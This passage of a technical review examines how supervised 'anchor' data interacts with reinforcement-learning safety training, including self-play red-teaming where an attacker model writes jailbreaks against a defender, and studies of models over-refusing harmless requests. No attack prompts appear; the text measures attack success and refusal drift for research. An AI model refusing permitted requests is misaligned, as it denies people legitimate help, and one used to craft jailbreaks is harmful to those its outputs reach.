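| Model | Start | Self-play | Self-play + SFT | Self-play, no template, no SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.866 | 0.509 | 0.554 | 0.355 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.864 | 0.334 | 0.484 | 0.379 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.742 | 0.272 | 0.372 | 0.341 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.675 | 0.144 | 0.192 | 0.009 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, abliterated | 0.991 | 0.536 | 0.240 | 0.062 |

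(The same two rows, and here the whole last column, come from the draft.)

Liu and colleagues trained eight copies of the anchored, abliterated Llama, and their WildJailbreak attack success rate was 0.240 ± 0.081. With that much variation, a difference of 0.10 in a single model could be chance. The draft's figures for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen also differed somewhat, at 0.247 without SFT and 0.419 with it. The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size, because attack success rose with SFT on both WildJailbreak and DAN in all four models that started with their safety training intact. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen lost the most on DAN, where its rate rose from 0.050 to 0.217, undoing half of the gain from self-play.

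The draft's results suggest that eroded refusals are not the main reason helpful examples weaken safety on disguised prompts. Some erosion is plausible, because if refusal spreads between similar prompts, as Lu and colleagues describe, willingness to answer should spread too. Practice in answering harmless look-alikes should then make the model a little more willing to answer the harmful originals. But the anchor's WildJailbreak prompts are plain, so if this were the main cause, attack success should have risen at least as much on plain harmful prompts as on disguised ones. Instead, on the plain harmful prompts of WildGuardTest, another safety test, attack success was already below 2 percent after self-play, and SFT lowered it further in all four models.

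Results from training without an attacker are also hard to reconcile with the idea that the helpful examples simply erode a defender's safety. As a comparison, Liu and colleagues trained defenders on a fixed set of prompts. Adding the same examples to that training reduced attack success on WildJailbreak in three of the four models and raised it only in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, so the examples did not consistently weaken defenders. They did shrink the advantage of training against a live attacker. In the draft, self-play beat fixed-prompt training on WildJailbreak by 0.18 to 0.32 without SFT, but by only 0.07 to 0.13 with it.

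One possible reason is that the anchor weakens the attacker, whose parameters it also changes. The available measurements don't support this. On the abliterated Llama, attacks from the anchored model were about as varied as those from self-play alone and were harder for the starting model to predict. The measurements don't rule it out, though, because varied and unpredictable attacks aren't necessarily effective. Another possibility is that the supervised gradient pulls both kinds of defender toward the same way of answering, which leaves them less to learn from the attacks. No experiment has separated these two effects.

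The abliterated Llama is the exception. SFT cut its WildJailbreak rate from 0.536 to 0.240 and its DAN rate from 0.537 to 0.396. It is the only model in the table that had to learn refusal almost from scratch, and it also lost by far the most on IFEval, where self-play lowered its score from 0.738 to 0.409. Perhaps the SFT examples taught it to reason coherently in the template, which it had never learned to do, and this helped it recognise attacks. That is a guess, but the result shows that a helpful-answer anchor doesn't always make a model less safe.

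Liu and colleagues also compared their models with latent adversarial training, which perturbs a model's internal activations during training, and with Circuit Breaker, which disrupts the activations behind harmful output. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, latent adversarial training cut the WildJailbreak rate to 0.228, far below the anchored model's 0.484, and the model still won 32.22 percent of AlpacaEval comparisons. But it answered only 55 percent of XSTest's harmless requests. Circuit Breaker kept the win rate at 35.52 percent but barely changed the WildJailbreak rate, which ended at 0.865.

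The draft also has no figures for the anchored models on attacks that unfold over several messages. Liu and colleagues did test self-play models without SFT on three-turn attacks, and the success rate fell from 76 to 42 percent for Llama but only from 88 to 80 percent for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen.

### Did the template cause the damage?

Liu and colleagues say they added the supervised examples because the game gives no reward for good conversation, so a policy that optimises the game reward alone gets worse at conversation. Their own ablation suggests that this explanation is incomplete at best. When they removed the reasoning template and kept the game, optimising the same kind of reward without any supervised examples barely changed the 14-billion-parameter Qwen's scores, which went from 36.91 to 37.73 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 0.804 to 0.799 on IFEval.

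The template instructs the model to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. The opponent and the judge receive only the answer. None of the starting models had learned this format, and the share of responses that broke it fell below a tenth after about 25 training steps.

The template and the reward probably combine to make answers short. After writing out its reasoning, a model may add only a brief conclusion, and the reward gives it no reason to write more. The KL penalty compares the policy with the starting model on the same prompt, template included, so it doesn't discourage short answers if the starting model is also brief in that setting. The supervised examples add full-length answers inside the template, which neither the reward nor the penalty provides.

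Other results support this. Defenders trained on fixed prompts, with no attacker role, also lost ability. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen fell to 26.39 on AlpacaEval 2 and the 7-billion one to 21.47, so learning to write attacks can't be the main cause. Like self-play, fixed-prompt training shortened the abliterated Llama's answers, to 607 characters, whereas self-play without the template left them at 2,069. When Liu and colleagues gave that Llama hard reasoning problems in its ordinary chat format, without the template, it did as well after self-play as before (0.603 against 0.599), even though the test requires written reasoning.

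The abliterated Llama is also the best evidence that the template doesn't fully explain the damage. Without the template, its AlpacaEval score still fell from 19.22 to 13.73 and its IFEval score from 0.738 to 0.479. Its answers had hardly become shorter, so something other than length had made them worse. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen also lost about two points without the template, compared with 20 with it. These five models suggest that the template accounts for nearly all the damage in the larger Qwen models and the ordinary Llama, but much less of it in a model that has to learn refusal from the beginning. Scoring each model inside the template before training would show directly how much the format lowers its scores.

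All of this assumes that Liu and colleagues added the supervised examples to the version with the template, and on this point the published paper contradicts itself. One passage attaches them to the version without the template. Another describes the resulting model as using hidden reasoning. The difference matters a great deal for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen:

| Version that received SFT | AlpacaEval 2 before and after adding SFT | IFEval before and after adding SFT |
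|---|---|---|
| With template | 20.99 → 38.09 | 0.691 → 0.743 |
| Without template | 37.73 → 38.09 | 0.799 → 0.743 |

If the second row is right, the anchor had almost nothing to repair and made the model worse at following precise instructions. The first row is more likely to be right, because the 30,000 examples all contain reasoning in the template's format, which would be no use to a model trained without it, and because, according to the draft, the main method adds SFT to the version with hidden reasoning.

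Even so, the anchored Qwen did no better overall than the one trained with neither template nor anchor. The two were level on AlpacaEval 2, but the anchored model scored lower on IFEval and, in the draft, was easier to attack on WildJailbreak and DAN. A developer who doesn't need private reasoning might do better to drop the template than to add an anchor. That would be a poor choice for Llama, because the version without the template answered only 45 percent of WildJailbreak's disguised harmless prompts, compared with 91 percent for the anchored version. Hidden reasoning also made the attacks more diverse.

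### Training time

Liu and colleagues give these times for a full run:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 1 h 51 min | 1 h 33 min |
| Fixed prompts + SFT | 3 h 35 min | 2 h 35 min |
| Self-play | 2 h 43 min | 2 h 14 min |
| Self-play + SFT | 3 h 33 min | 2 h 59 min |

Self-play takes 44 to 47 percent longer than training on fixed prompts. This is close to the expected increase, since the attacker's rewrites add 50 percent more samples. The supervised examples add another 45 to 50 minutes to self-play, or about a third. This is a smaller relative increase than in InstructGPT, where pretraining text roughly doubled the training time.

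With fixed prompts, the same examples add 63 minutes for Qwen and 105 for Llama. The supervised gradients should take about the same time in either setting, so part of the difference must have another cause. Longer answers may contribute, because an anchored policy writes more in every game and the software has to wait for it to finish. These times exclude the step before training in which the starting model writes 30,000 answers and then a piece of reasoning for each.

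## When to take the supervised steps

PPO-ptx and Self-RedTeam both add a supervised gradient to every reinforcement-learning update. Developers could instead use the same examples before reinforcement learning starts, in separate blocks during it, or only when the model gets worse. In the pseudocode below, `rl` is the reinforcement-learning gradient on fresh responses, `sft` is the supervised gradient on saved answers, and `step` updates the parameters once.

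```
SEQUENTIAL
  repeat S times:   step(sft)
  repeat R times:   step(rl)

SUMMED
  repeat R times:   step(rl + λ × sft)

ALTERNATING
  repeat:
      M times:      step(rl)
      N times:      step(sft)

TRIGGERED
  repeat R times:
      step(rl)
      for each prompt on which every sampled response failed:
          put the prompt and a good answer in the buffer
      if the buffer holds a full batch:
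          step(sft on the buffer), then empty it
      if benign compliance is below a set floor:
          step(sft on saved helpful answers)
```

A triggered schedule needs only one of its two conditions, failed prompts or a falling score.

### Two opposing gradients

Suppose two numbers describe a model: w, its willingness to answer anything that sounds dangerous, and d, its skill at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Each reinforcement-learning gradient changes (w, d) by (−3, +1), and each supervised gradient changes it by (+2, +1). Their sum is (−1, +2). The supervised gradient cancels two thirds of the push toward refusal, while the two improvements in discrimination add up.

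With a learning rate of 0.01 and 100 constant gradients of each kind, the first three schedules all end at (−1, +2), but w takes a different path in each:

| Schedule | Path of w |
|---|---|
| Sequential | 0 → +2 → −1 |
| Summed | 0 → −1, steadily |
| Alternating, in blocks of 50 | 0 → −1.5 → −0.5 → −2 → −1 |

Under the alternating schedule, the model would be twice as reluctant just after the second reinforcement-learning block as it would be one block later. Developers who always test at the same point in the cycle would never see this swing. A trigger that allows only one supervised step per update can't hold w at the floor, because each supervised step recovers only 0.02 of the 0.03 just lost.

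Real gradients change as the model's weights change, so the endpoints differ too. The supervised gradient on a token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability, so it shrinks as the answer becomes likely. Training on helpful answers in advance can therefore offset only a limited amount of later refusal training. In the summed schedule, the supervised gradient grows again as soon as reinforcement learning makes those answers less likely.

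Adam, the usual optimiser, complicates separate steps because it follows a running average of recent gradients, typically 0.9 times the old average plus 0.1 times the new gradient. After a long reinforcement-learning block, the average for w is −3. The first supervised step raises it only to −2.5, so the model still moves toward refusal, and the average doesn't turn positive until the ninth supervised step. A shorter supervised block would have most of its effect during the next reinforcement-learning block.

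Giving each loss its own optimiser prevents this carry-over, but multiplying the supervised loss by the mixing coefficient λ then has almost no effect, because Adam divides each gradient by its typical recent size. Developers would have to adjust the number of supervised steps or the learning rate for those steps instead.

In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) combine SFT with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on fixed pairs of better and worse answers. Their ALRIGHT method avoids long swings by picking one of the two losses at random before each update. The probabilities are fixed, so on average it follows the same weighted sum as the summed schedule. For a simplified model, they prove that on some datasets, training on one loss and then the other leaves a gap from the best compromise that longer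 training doesn't close. They reject summing because it needs memory for two computations at once, but storing one gradient before computing the next, as PPO-ptx does, should avoid much of that extra memory use.

### How heavy should an early supervised stage be?

*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* uses the sequential schedule in its recipe, TARS. It first fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 3,600 examples of reasoning and answers that DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, wrote for 1,000 harmful prompts. It then ran reinforcement learning on harmful and harmless prompts. The light version of the supervised stage used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and three passes through the data, while the heavy version used 1 × 10⁻⁴ and six passes.

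The lightly trained model had a better balance of safety and refusal after reinforcement learning, and a wider range of trade-offs when the researchers varied the share of harmful prompts. They think this is because it wrote more diverse responses and so explored more ways of being helpful on harmless prompts.

Variety could matter so much because training can reinforce an answer only if the model samples one. TARS samples eight responses to each prompt. If the model refuses a harmless request 90 percent of the time, there is a 57 percent chance that at least one of the eight is an answer. If it refuses 99 percent of the time, the chance is 8 percent.

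The comparison used a single small model and changed the learning rate and the number of passes together, so their separate effects are unknown. All the supervised prompts were harmful, so the comparison is evidence about preparing a model for safety training, but only weak evidence about how much to train on helpful answers.

Stopping early limits the total change in the model. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, limit how fast it changes, by applying PPO's clipping rule to supervised examples. Let r be a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under a recent copy. Training maximises the average of

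min( r, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) )

where clip keeps r between the two limits. The gradient is r × ∇ log π while r is at most 1 + ε, and zero above that. With ε at 0.28, a token drops out of the update once its probability has risen by more than 28 percent. The software replaces the copy with the current policy every few steps, so the model can still move a long way. Raising a token from 1 to 50 percent takes about 16 replacements.

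Zhu and colleagues trained two models on long mathematical solutions and then gave them IFEval, the test of precise instruction-following:

| Model and test | Start | SFT | SFT with KL penalty | Proximal SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 38.0 | 48.0 | 47.1 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, IFEval | 73.9 | 54.4 | 55.4 | 73.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 20.1 | 36.8 | 34.5 | 35.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 78.1 | 33.5 | 34.2 | 69.8 |

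Clipping lowered the mathematics score by about one point and prevented most of the loss on IFEval, while the KL penalty prevented almost none of it. Later reinforcement learning on mathematics did not repair the damage from ordinary SFT. After that training, Llama's IFEval score was 31.9 with ordinary SFT and 71.0 with Proximal SFT, and the clipped versions of both models also finished slightly ahead in mathematics. However, when Zhu and colleagues began with a warm-up of ordinary SFT, the IFEval scores fell to 55.1 and 33.1 even though clipping followed.

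These experiments did not measure attacks or over-refusal. The method should be suitable for preserving existing behaviour, but it would be slow to reverse a refusal that had already become near certain.

### Interleaving and changing the weights

Most recent methods for combining the two kinds of training come from work on mathematical reasoning. In that work, the saved answers are worked solutions from a stronger model, and the reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

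The order of the stages makes a large difference. In *SRFT*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model in several ways and compared average scores on five tests. Reinforcement learning alone scored 49.4, SFT followed by reinforcement learning scored 52.5, and reinforcement learning followed by SFT scored 37.4. Adding a KL penalty to the late SFT stage raised that last score only to 38.3. A round of SFT after safety training therefore looks like a risky way to repair refusal drift, at least when the answers come from another model. The SRFT method itself, which applies both losses in every batch with weights that depend on the policy's entropy (how widely it spreads its probability over possible next tokens), scored 59.1.

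ReLIFT is a triggered schedule. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't*, sample eight solutions to each problem. If all eight are wrong, the problem goes into a buffer with a correct solution, and a full buffer sets off one supervised step. This fits a gap in GRPO, which learns nothing from a group of equal scores. Using the same Qwen model, they compared several schedules on five mathematics tests and MMLU-Pro, a harder relative of MMLU:

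| Supervised steps | Average score |
|---|---|
| When the buffer of failed problems fills | 52.6 |
| Same trigger, but with easier problems in the buffer | 45.5 |
| Every eight reinforcement-learning steps | 49.1 |
| After every reinforcement-learning step | 23.8 |
| All before reinforcement learning | 50.7–50.8 |

Choosing easier problems hurt performance more than using a fixed timetable did. The collapse in the fourth row has more than one possible cause, since that run also used over five times as many solutions as the triggered one. But a separate test had a similar result. Halving the buffer from 64 problems to 32, which makes supervised steps more frequent, cut accuracy after 400 steps from 49.0 to 41.1 percent.

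Ma and colleagues also report 48.6 for summing the losses, but that result is hard to trust. All six average answer lengths and three of the six test scores are identical to those of their purely supervised model, which suggests a copying error.

CHORD changes the weights during training. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, minimise

(1 − μ) × reinforcement-learning loss + μ × supervised loss

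Setting μ to 1 and later to 0 gives the sequential schedule, and switching it between 1 and 0 repeatedly gives the alternating one. Zhang and colleagues instead lower μ from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps. The mixing coefficient, λ = μ/(1 − μ), therefore falls from 9 to about 0.05. Their second version holds μ at 0.1 and multiplies each token's supervised loss by p(1 − p), where p is the probability the policy assigns to that token. This weight is largest when p is 0.5.

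Training started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general chat model. AMC and AIME are mathematics competitions, and the last column gives the average answer length on mathematics problems.

| Training | AMC | AIME 2025 | MMLU-Pro | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 6.7 | 24.7 | 659 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 52.1 | 8.5 | 45.8 | 1,423 |
| Best SFT model, then reinforcement learning | 58.4 | 16.3 | 51.3 | 4,830 |
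| Falling μ | 60.8 | 17.9 | 43.3 | 6,081 |
| Fixed μ with token weights | 62.5 | 17.2 | 56.2 | 2,444 |

The falling weight μ improved math scores but left MMLU-Pro scores below those from reinforcement learning alone, and the model picked up its teacher's long-winded style. Token weights avoided both problems. Without token weights, a fixed μ did worse than a falling one at every value tried, and even the smallest value, 0.02, brought no significant gain over reinforcement learning alone. Zhang and colleagues also tied μ to the average reward, so that supervision faded as the policy improved, but this took a lot of tuning to work.

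### A faulty baseline

Several of these comparisons were unfair to the sequential schedule. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced the problem to two bugs in common training software. The worse one was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models. Training software often splits a batch into small pieces and adds up their gradients, but with one memory-saving option switched on, DeepSpeed passed only the first piece's gradient to the optimiser. The other bug gave the wrong weight to batches of unequal length. In SRFT's case, the baseline used a learning rate ten times lower than in the other studies.

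With these faults fixed, SFT followed by reinforcement learning averaged 57.0 on six mathematics tests, against 53.2 for SRFT, the best of the five mixed methods they compared. The next table recalculates the corrected average on the tests that each earlier study used:

| Method | Its own score | Its sequential baseline | Corrected sequential training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLIFT | 52.6 | 50.7–50.8 | 58.9 |
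| SRFT | 59.1 | 52.5 | 62.5 |

The gap was far wider on Llama 3.1 8B, which started out much weaker at mathematics, at 43.7 against 21.5 for the best mixed method. However, SRFT kept a small lead on three tests outside mathematics, scoring 62.5 against 59.9.

The correction undermines the claim that mixing beats a proper supervised stage. It matters less for ReLIFT's comparison of triggers and timetables, because the optimiser bug affected only the separate SFT runs. Limozin and colleagues didn't test CHORD. They also point out that nobody had tried these methods on top of a well-trained SFT model, which is where safety training normally starts.

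A fault like the DeepSpeed bug could also affect training that sums gradients. If the software stores the reinforcement-learning gradient first and adds the anchor's gradient afterwards, it could lose the anchor's gradient without any error message. A few training steps are enough to check that the anchor changes the update.

### From mathematics to safety

There appears to be no direct comparison of these schedules in online safety training. TARS varied only the strength of the first stage, and Liu and colleagues either summed Self-RedTeam's examples into every update or left them out. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning for making reasoning models safer, but did not compare ways of scheduling the two together. One of its two safety tests treats a higher refusal rate as safer, so it would have scored refusal drift as an improvement. The nearest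 comparison in alignment training is by Fernando and colleagues, whose methods beat sequential training with DPO by up to 3 percent on MMLU and 31 percent in win rate. However, DPO uses fixed answer pairs, so this comparison leaves out the feedback between a changing policy and its own new responses.

Adam's running averages work the same way whatever the subject, so the warnings about short blocks and badly timed tests should carry over, but the scores probably won't. A self-distilled anchor repeats answers the policy could already give, so it should cause less initial disruption than solutions from a stronger model, which teach the policy things it can't yet do. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this in methods that relied heavily on imitation, which could gain more when the teacher's style was close to the policy's own.

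CHORD lowers the weight on its supervised loss as training proceeds, which may work poorly for safety. In mathematics, the policy needs supervised examples less as it improves, but the pressure to refuse can last as long as the reinforcement learning does. A fading supervised loss would do little to counter that pressure later in training.

The token weights have a similar drawback. A token with probability 0.5 gets a weight of 0.25, while one with probability 0.01 gets about 0.01. When a policy has come to refuse a harmless request, the opening words of a helpful answer have very low probability. Training would then improve the rest of the answer but hardly make the policy more likely to begin it.

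Triggers are promising when the model refuses so consistently that sampling never produces an answer. But the correcting example depends on the prompt: a refusal of a harmless prompt is corrected with a helpful answer, while a harmful response to a harmful prompt is usually corrected with a refusal. If a strong attacker fills a shared buffer with its successes, the supervised steps will push the model further toward refusing. Developers could avoid this by admitting only harmless prompts to the buffer and using the reward alone to train on harmful ones.

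## Which data to mix in

An anchor directly constrains only the text it contains. It can protect other behaviour only to the extent that the same parameters produce both. *InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) shows that a KL penalty on the model's own answers pulls the model back like a spring, as does the pretraining text in PPO-ptx. A parameter change that does not alter the model's next-token probabilities on those answers incurs no penalty, even if it makes the model refuse every question about medicine.

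Developers have four main kinds of text to choose from:

| Data | What the loss acts on directly | What it reaches only by generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Continuing documents, with the languages, facts and code in the sample | Chat answers and decisions about whether to help |
| Ordinary helpful answers | Length, format and quality of replies to plain requests | Compliance with harmless requests that look harmful |
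| Borderline requests with helpful answers | Helping despite alarming words or subjects | Alarming subjects missing from the set, and most general skills |
| Original post-training data | Whatever that data taught, including its refusals | Behaviour that the model learned in other stages |

### General answers or borderline ones?

Ordinary helpful answers are the usual choice because they are plentiful. But Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that even a large supply of them can leave over-refusal almost unchanged. They attribute this to the harmless wording in harmful prompts, which they call refusal triggers. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video contains "Can you help me" and "create a video". Safety training pairs the whole prompt with a refusal, so the model can come to associate those harmless phrases with refusing too.

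The researchers extracted the triggers by having GPT-4o remove only the harmful intent from each harmful training prompt. A question about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. They kept a rewritten prompt only if GPT-4o would answer it.

An "uncensored" Llama 3, which seldom refuses anything, refused 4 percent of these rewritten prompts before safety training and all of them after SFT on refusals alone. Giving harmless examples four fifths of the weight in the loss lowered the refusal rate only to 71 percent. The model refused fewer of the looser paraphrases, which dropped some of the original details, down to 45 percent for the loosest. In a separate test on Llama 2, the ordinary requests that the model refused were also closer to the triggers in its internal activations than those it answered.

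Xue and colleagues then compared two sets of harmless training data, one of about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions and answers, and one of 248 examples built from the triggers. They used three training methods: ordinary SFT, reinforcement learning with PPO, and "prefilled" SFT, in which each refusal follows a few words of apparent compliance so that the model learns to stop midway.

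The next table gives refusal rates on four harmless sets and attack success rates on two harmful ones, all in percent. Koala contains general requests and GSM8K contains school math problems. JBench-B has harmless counterparts to harmful requests, and OR-Bench-Hard has borderline requests that strong models often refuse.

| Model and training | Harmless data | Koala | GSM8K | JBench-B | OR-Bench-Hard | SorryBench attacks | HEx-PHI attacks |
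|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, before | – | 5.0 | 0 | 10 | 16.8 | 85.7 | 84.6 |
| Llama 3, SFT | Alpaca | 57.2 | 95.8 | 96 | 99.9 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Llama 3, SFT | Matched | 21.1 | 1.0 | 56 | 59.2 | 8.0 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3, reinforcement learning | Alpaca | 6.7 | 0 | 67 | 98.5 | 8.2 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3, reinforcement learning | Matched | 4.4 | 0 | 18 | 57.1 | 25.3 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5, before | – | 3.3 | 0 | 6 | 10.4 | 90.7 | 87.9 |
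| Qwen2.5, SFT | Alpaca | 43.3 | 30.4 | 90 | 99.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5, SFT | Matched | 15.0 | 0 | 75 | 51.6 | 4.9 | 3.6 |
| Llama 2, before | – | 7.8 | 0.2 | 56 | 4.9 | 47.6 | 62.4 |
| Llama 2, prefilled SFT | Alpaca | 33.3 | 51.2 | 92 | 99.9 | 18.2 | 3.3 |
| Llama 2, prefilled SFT | Matched | 12.2 | 1.0 | 39 | 55.3 | 25.1 | 5.8 |

(The Llama 3 and Qwen models are both uncensored versions. The attacks on Llama 2 supply the opening words of a compliant answer.)

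In the reinforcement-learning rows, Llama 3 with Alpaca mixed in still answered plain requests almost as before, but it refused nearly every request in OR-Bench-Hard. A developer who tested only on Koala and GSM8K would have seen no drift. Matched data reduced refusals on both borderline sets, but more attacks succeeded.

These rows come from a single model, and it is unclear whether the harmless examples acted as an anchor. Xue and colleagues' reinforcement-learning objective has a reward and a KL penalty but no likelihood loss on example answers, so the harmless examples may have served only as extra prompts for the reward to score.

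A toy calculation shows why general data can fail in this way. Suppose the model refuses when the score a × h + b × c is high. Here h is 1 if the request has harmful intent, c is 1 if it contains the surrounding wording, and the weights a and b start at zero. Training the model to refuse a harmful prompt with both features adds 1 to each weight. An Alpaca example with neither feature leaves the weights unchanged, so the harmful prompt scores 2 and its harmless look-alike, which has only the wording, scores 1. Training on a helpful answer to a matched example, which also has only the wording, subtracts 1 from b. This lowers the look-alike's score to 0, but it also lowers the harmful prompt's score to 1, which would make attacks easier.

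A further test suggests that similarity matters in its own right, and that the 248 examples did not work better merely because the model saw each of them more often. When Xue and colleagues built the harmless data from looser paraphrases of the triggers, Llama 3's refusal rate on Koala after SFT rose from 21 percent to 55 and then 60 percent, about the same as with Alpaca. Attack success on SorryBench fell from 8 percent to about 4.

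With matching, models still refused more than half of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts in every setting. Xue and colleagues write that their data brought refusals below the starting level, but in the SFT runs no refusal rate fell below its starting value. They detected refusals by keywords, and if a response to a harmful prompt contained none of them, they counted it as a successful attack. A model trained to give lawful versions of dangerous advice may do the same when an attacker asks, and this scoring would count the reply as harmful. The loss of safety may therefore be smaller than it looks.

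Refusal rates with general data can be high without always reaching the 99 percent seen here. After Lu and colleagues trained models on Alpaca examples and refusals, Llama 3 refused 41 percent of borderline requests from OR-Bench, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 refused 66 percent. When they added XSTest's borderline requests with helpful answers to the training data, the Qwen model's refusal rate on OR-Bench fell to 47 percent, Llama's stayed at 41, and a smaller Qwen model's rose slightly. The larger Qwen still refused about a quarter of the requests in XSTest, even though XSTest was now part of its training data.

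The two studies found different effects from adding a few hundred borderline examples. In Xue and colleagues' experiment, these examples made up all the harmless data and came from the same prompts the model was learning to refuse. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, they were a small addition to 20,000 others and had no special connection to the harmful prompts. Either difference could explain why Lu and colleagues saw a weaker effect.

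### Who should write the answers?

Once developers have chosen the prompts, they can take the answers from an existing dataset, from a stronger model or from the starting model itself. Consider one position in an answer. Let p be the policy's next-token probabilities there, and q the probabilities from which the answer's author drew the next token. The likelihood loss has an average gradient, with respect to the scores that the policy gives each token, of

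p − q

If the starting model wrote the answer, the answer's distribution matches the policy's when training begins, so the anchor's average pull is zero. If a person or another model wrote it, the two distributions differ from the first step, and the anchor moves the policy towards that author's style even if there is no damage to repair.

Shi and colleagues tested this in supervised training on new facts. They trained three models of about 4 billion parameters on 9,600 question-and-answer pairs from energy and engineering documents and, separately, on 9,600 pairs from biomedical articles. The training answers were short, and after training the median reply to IFEval prompts fell from 190 words to 20. MMLU scores, computed here from the probabilities of the answer options, hardly changed. Self-RedTeam's models showed a similar pattern without their anchor.

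Each starting model first gave one answer to each of 9,600 general prompts, which covered instruction following, academic subjects, mathematics, code and translation. To prevent the damage, training then mixed these answers with the new facts in equal numbers. The results below are averages over three models and two subjects. Forgetting is the average fall across five general tests, in percentage points. Length is the length of the trained model's IFEval replies relative to the starting model's.

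| Text in the anchor | Loss | IFEval change | Forgetting | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −44.9 | 28.1 | 0.11 |
| The new factual answers | KL | −43.3 | 20.6 | 0.19 |
| Own text, written without a prompt | KL | −14.2 | 9.2 | 0.62 |
| General prompts, dataset's answers | Likelihood | −7.4 | 7.5 | 0.74 |
| General prompts, own answers | Likelihood | −4.0 | 3.1 | 0.82 |
| General prompts, own answers | KL | −2.6 | 2.4 | 0.85 |

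The models learned roughly the same number of new facts in every case. The fourth and fifth rows differ mainly in who wrote the answers, and using the dataset's answers more than doubled the forgetting. One model, SmolLM3, lost 12 to 18 points on MMLU with the dataset's answers, but the forgetting still more than doubles when SmolLM3 is excluded. The dataset's answers did slightly better in one of the six settings.

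Many of those outside answers opened with an empty reasoning block, and SmolLM3 started doing the same. Shi and colleagues removed the blocks and trained it again, but its MMLU scores didn't recover and its average forgetting got worse. The two sets of answers clearly differed in style, but that may not fully explain the damage.

The effect of mixing in pretraining text can depend on the loss used. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama chat model to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Llama's original corpus is not public, so they used text from the OLMo 3 corpus as a substitute. Adding an ordinary likelihood loss on that text made the model forget more than training on Verilog alone. A KL penalty on the same text prevented nearly all the forgetting, because it trains the model to keep its old predictions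 about the text instead of learning to reproduce it. The KL penalty also worked well on documents that the model generated from only a start-of-text marker.

In Shi and colleagues' comparison, however, unprompted text of this kind protected chat behaviour much less than answers to instructions did. The two findings are compatible, since Marek and colleagues measured forgetting with multiple-choice tests, and scores on one such test, MMLU, hardly changed in Shi and colleagues' experiment either.

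In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models on the models' own answers to harmful and harmless prompts. An earlier method, SafeChain, uses the same prompts but takes its answers from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. On four reasoning tests, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 64.9 before training, 60.9 after SafeChain and 64.4 after ThinkSafe. At 8 billion parameters, the model's average was higher after either method than before training.

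Using a teacher of similar size did not prevent the loss in reasoning. When the 1.7-billion-parameter model learned from the answers of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, its reasoning average fell by 22.6 points. Over-refusal followed a different pattern, with models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers refusing at most 2 percent of XSTest's harmless requests and models trained on their own answers refusing up to 6.4 percent. But the SafeChain models were generally much easier to misuse, so these refusal rates are not evidence that outside answers give a better balance between preventing misuse and answering harmless requests.

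All these experiments used supervised training. The argument from p − q should also hold for an anchor in online reinforcement learning, but the numbers may differ. Shi and colleagues did not test safety behaviour.

### Adding the original post-training data

A developer who has the original post-training data can also replay it. This data covers many skills in the model's own chat format, and the model has already learned from it. However, people or other models may have written the answers, and if reinforcement learning has since changed the model, training on them may move it back towards its earlier behaviour.

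Jupiter-N combines original data with self-written answers. Drayson (2026), in *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, adapted Nemotron 3 Super, an open 120-billion-parameter model, to Welsh, British culture and work in a computer terminal. The mixture of about 116,000 examples included three replay sets:

| Replay set | Examples |
|---|---|
| The model's own answers to chat and instruction prompts | 8,200 |
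| The model's own long reasoning | 2,060 |
| Original instruction-following data | 15,000 |

Drayson reports that the starting model wrote 22 percent of the data. That is the combined share of all three sets, so the figure apparently counts the original data as written by the model.

Trial runs on a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron suggest that replay mainly protects the skills covered by the replayed data. Without the self-written chat answers, the IFEval score fell from 88.7 to 86.1 and the GSM8K score from 85.8 to 81.7. Adding them brought IFEval back to 88.2 but left GSM8K at 81.1. Drayson also changed other training settings between runs, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the chat answers.

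The final 120-billion-parameter model kept its mathematics score and slightly improved on IFEval. It also completed fewer harmful tasks on AgentHarm, a safety test for agents (with reasoning turned off, 73.4 percent compared with 78.6 percent). There was no full-size run without replay. Over-refusal wasn't tested either, so some of the safety gain could come from the model refusing more readily.

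### Filtering the model's own answers

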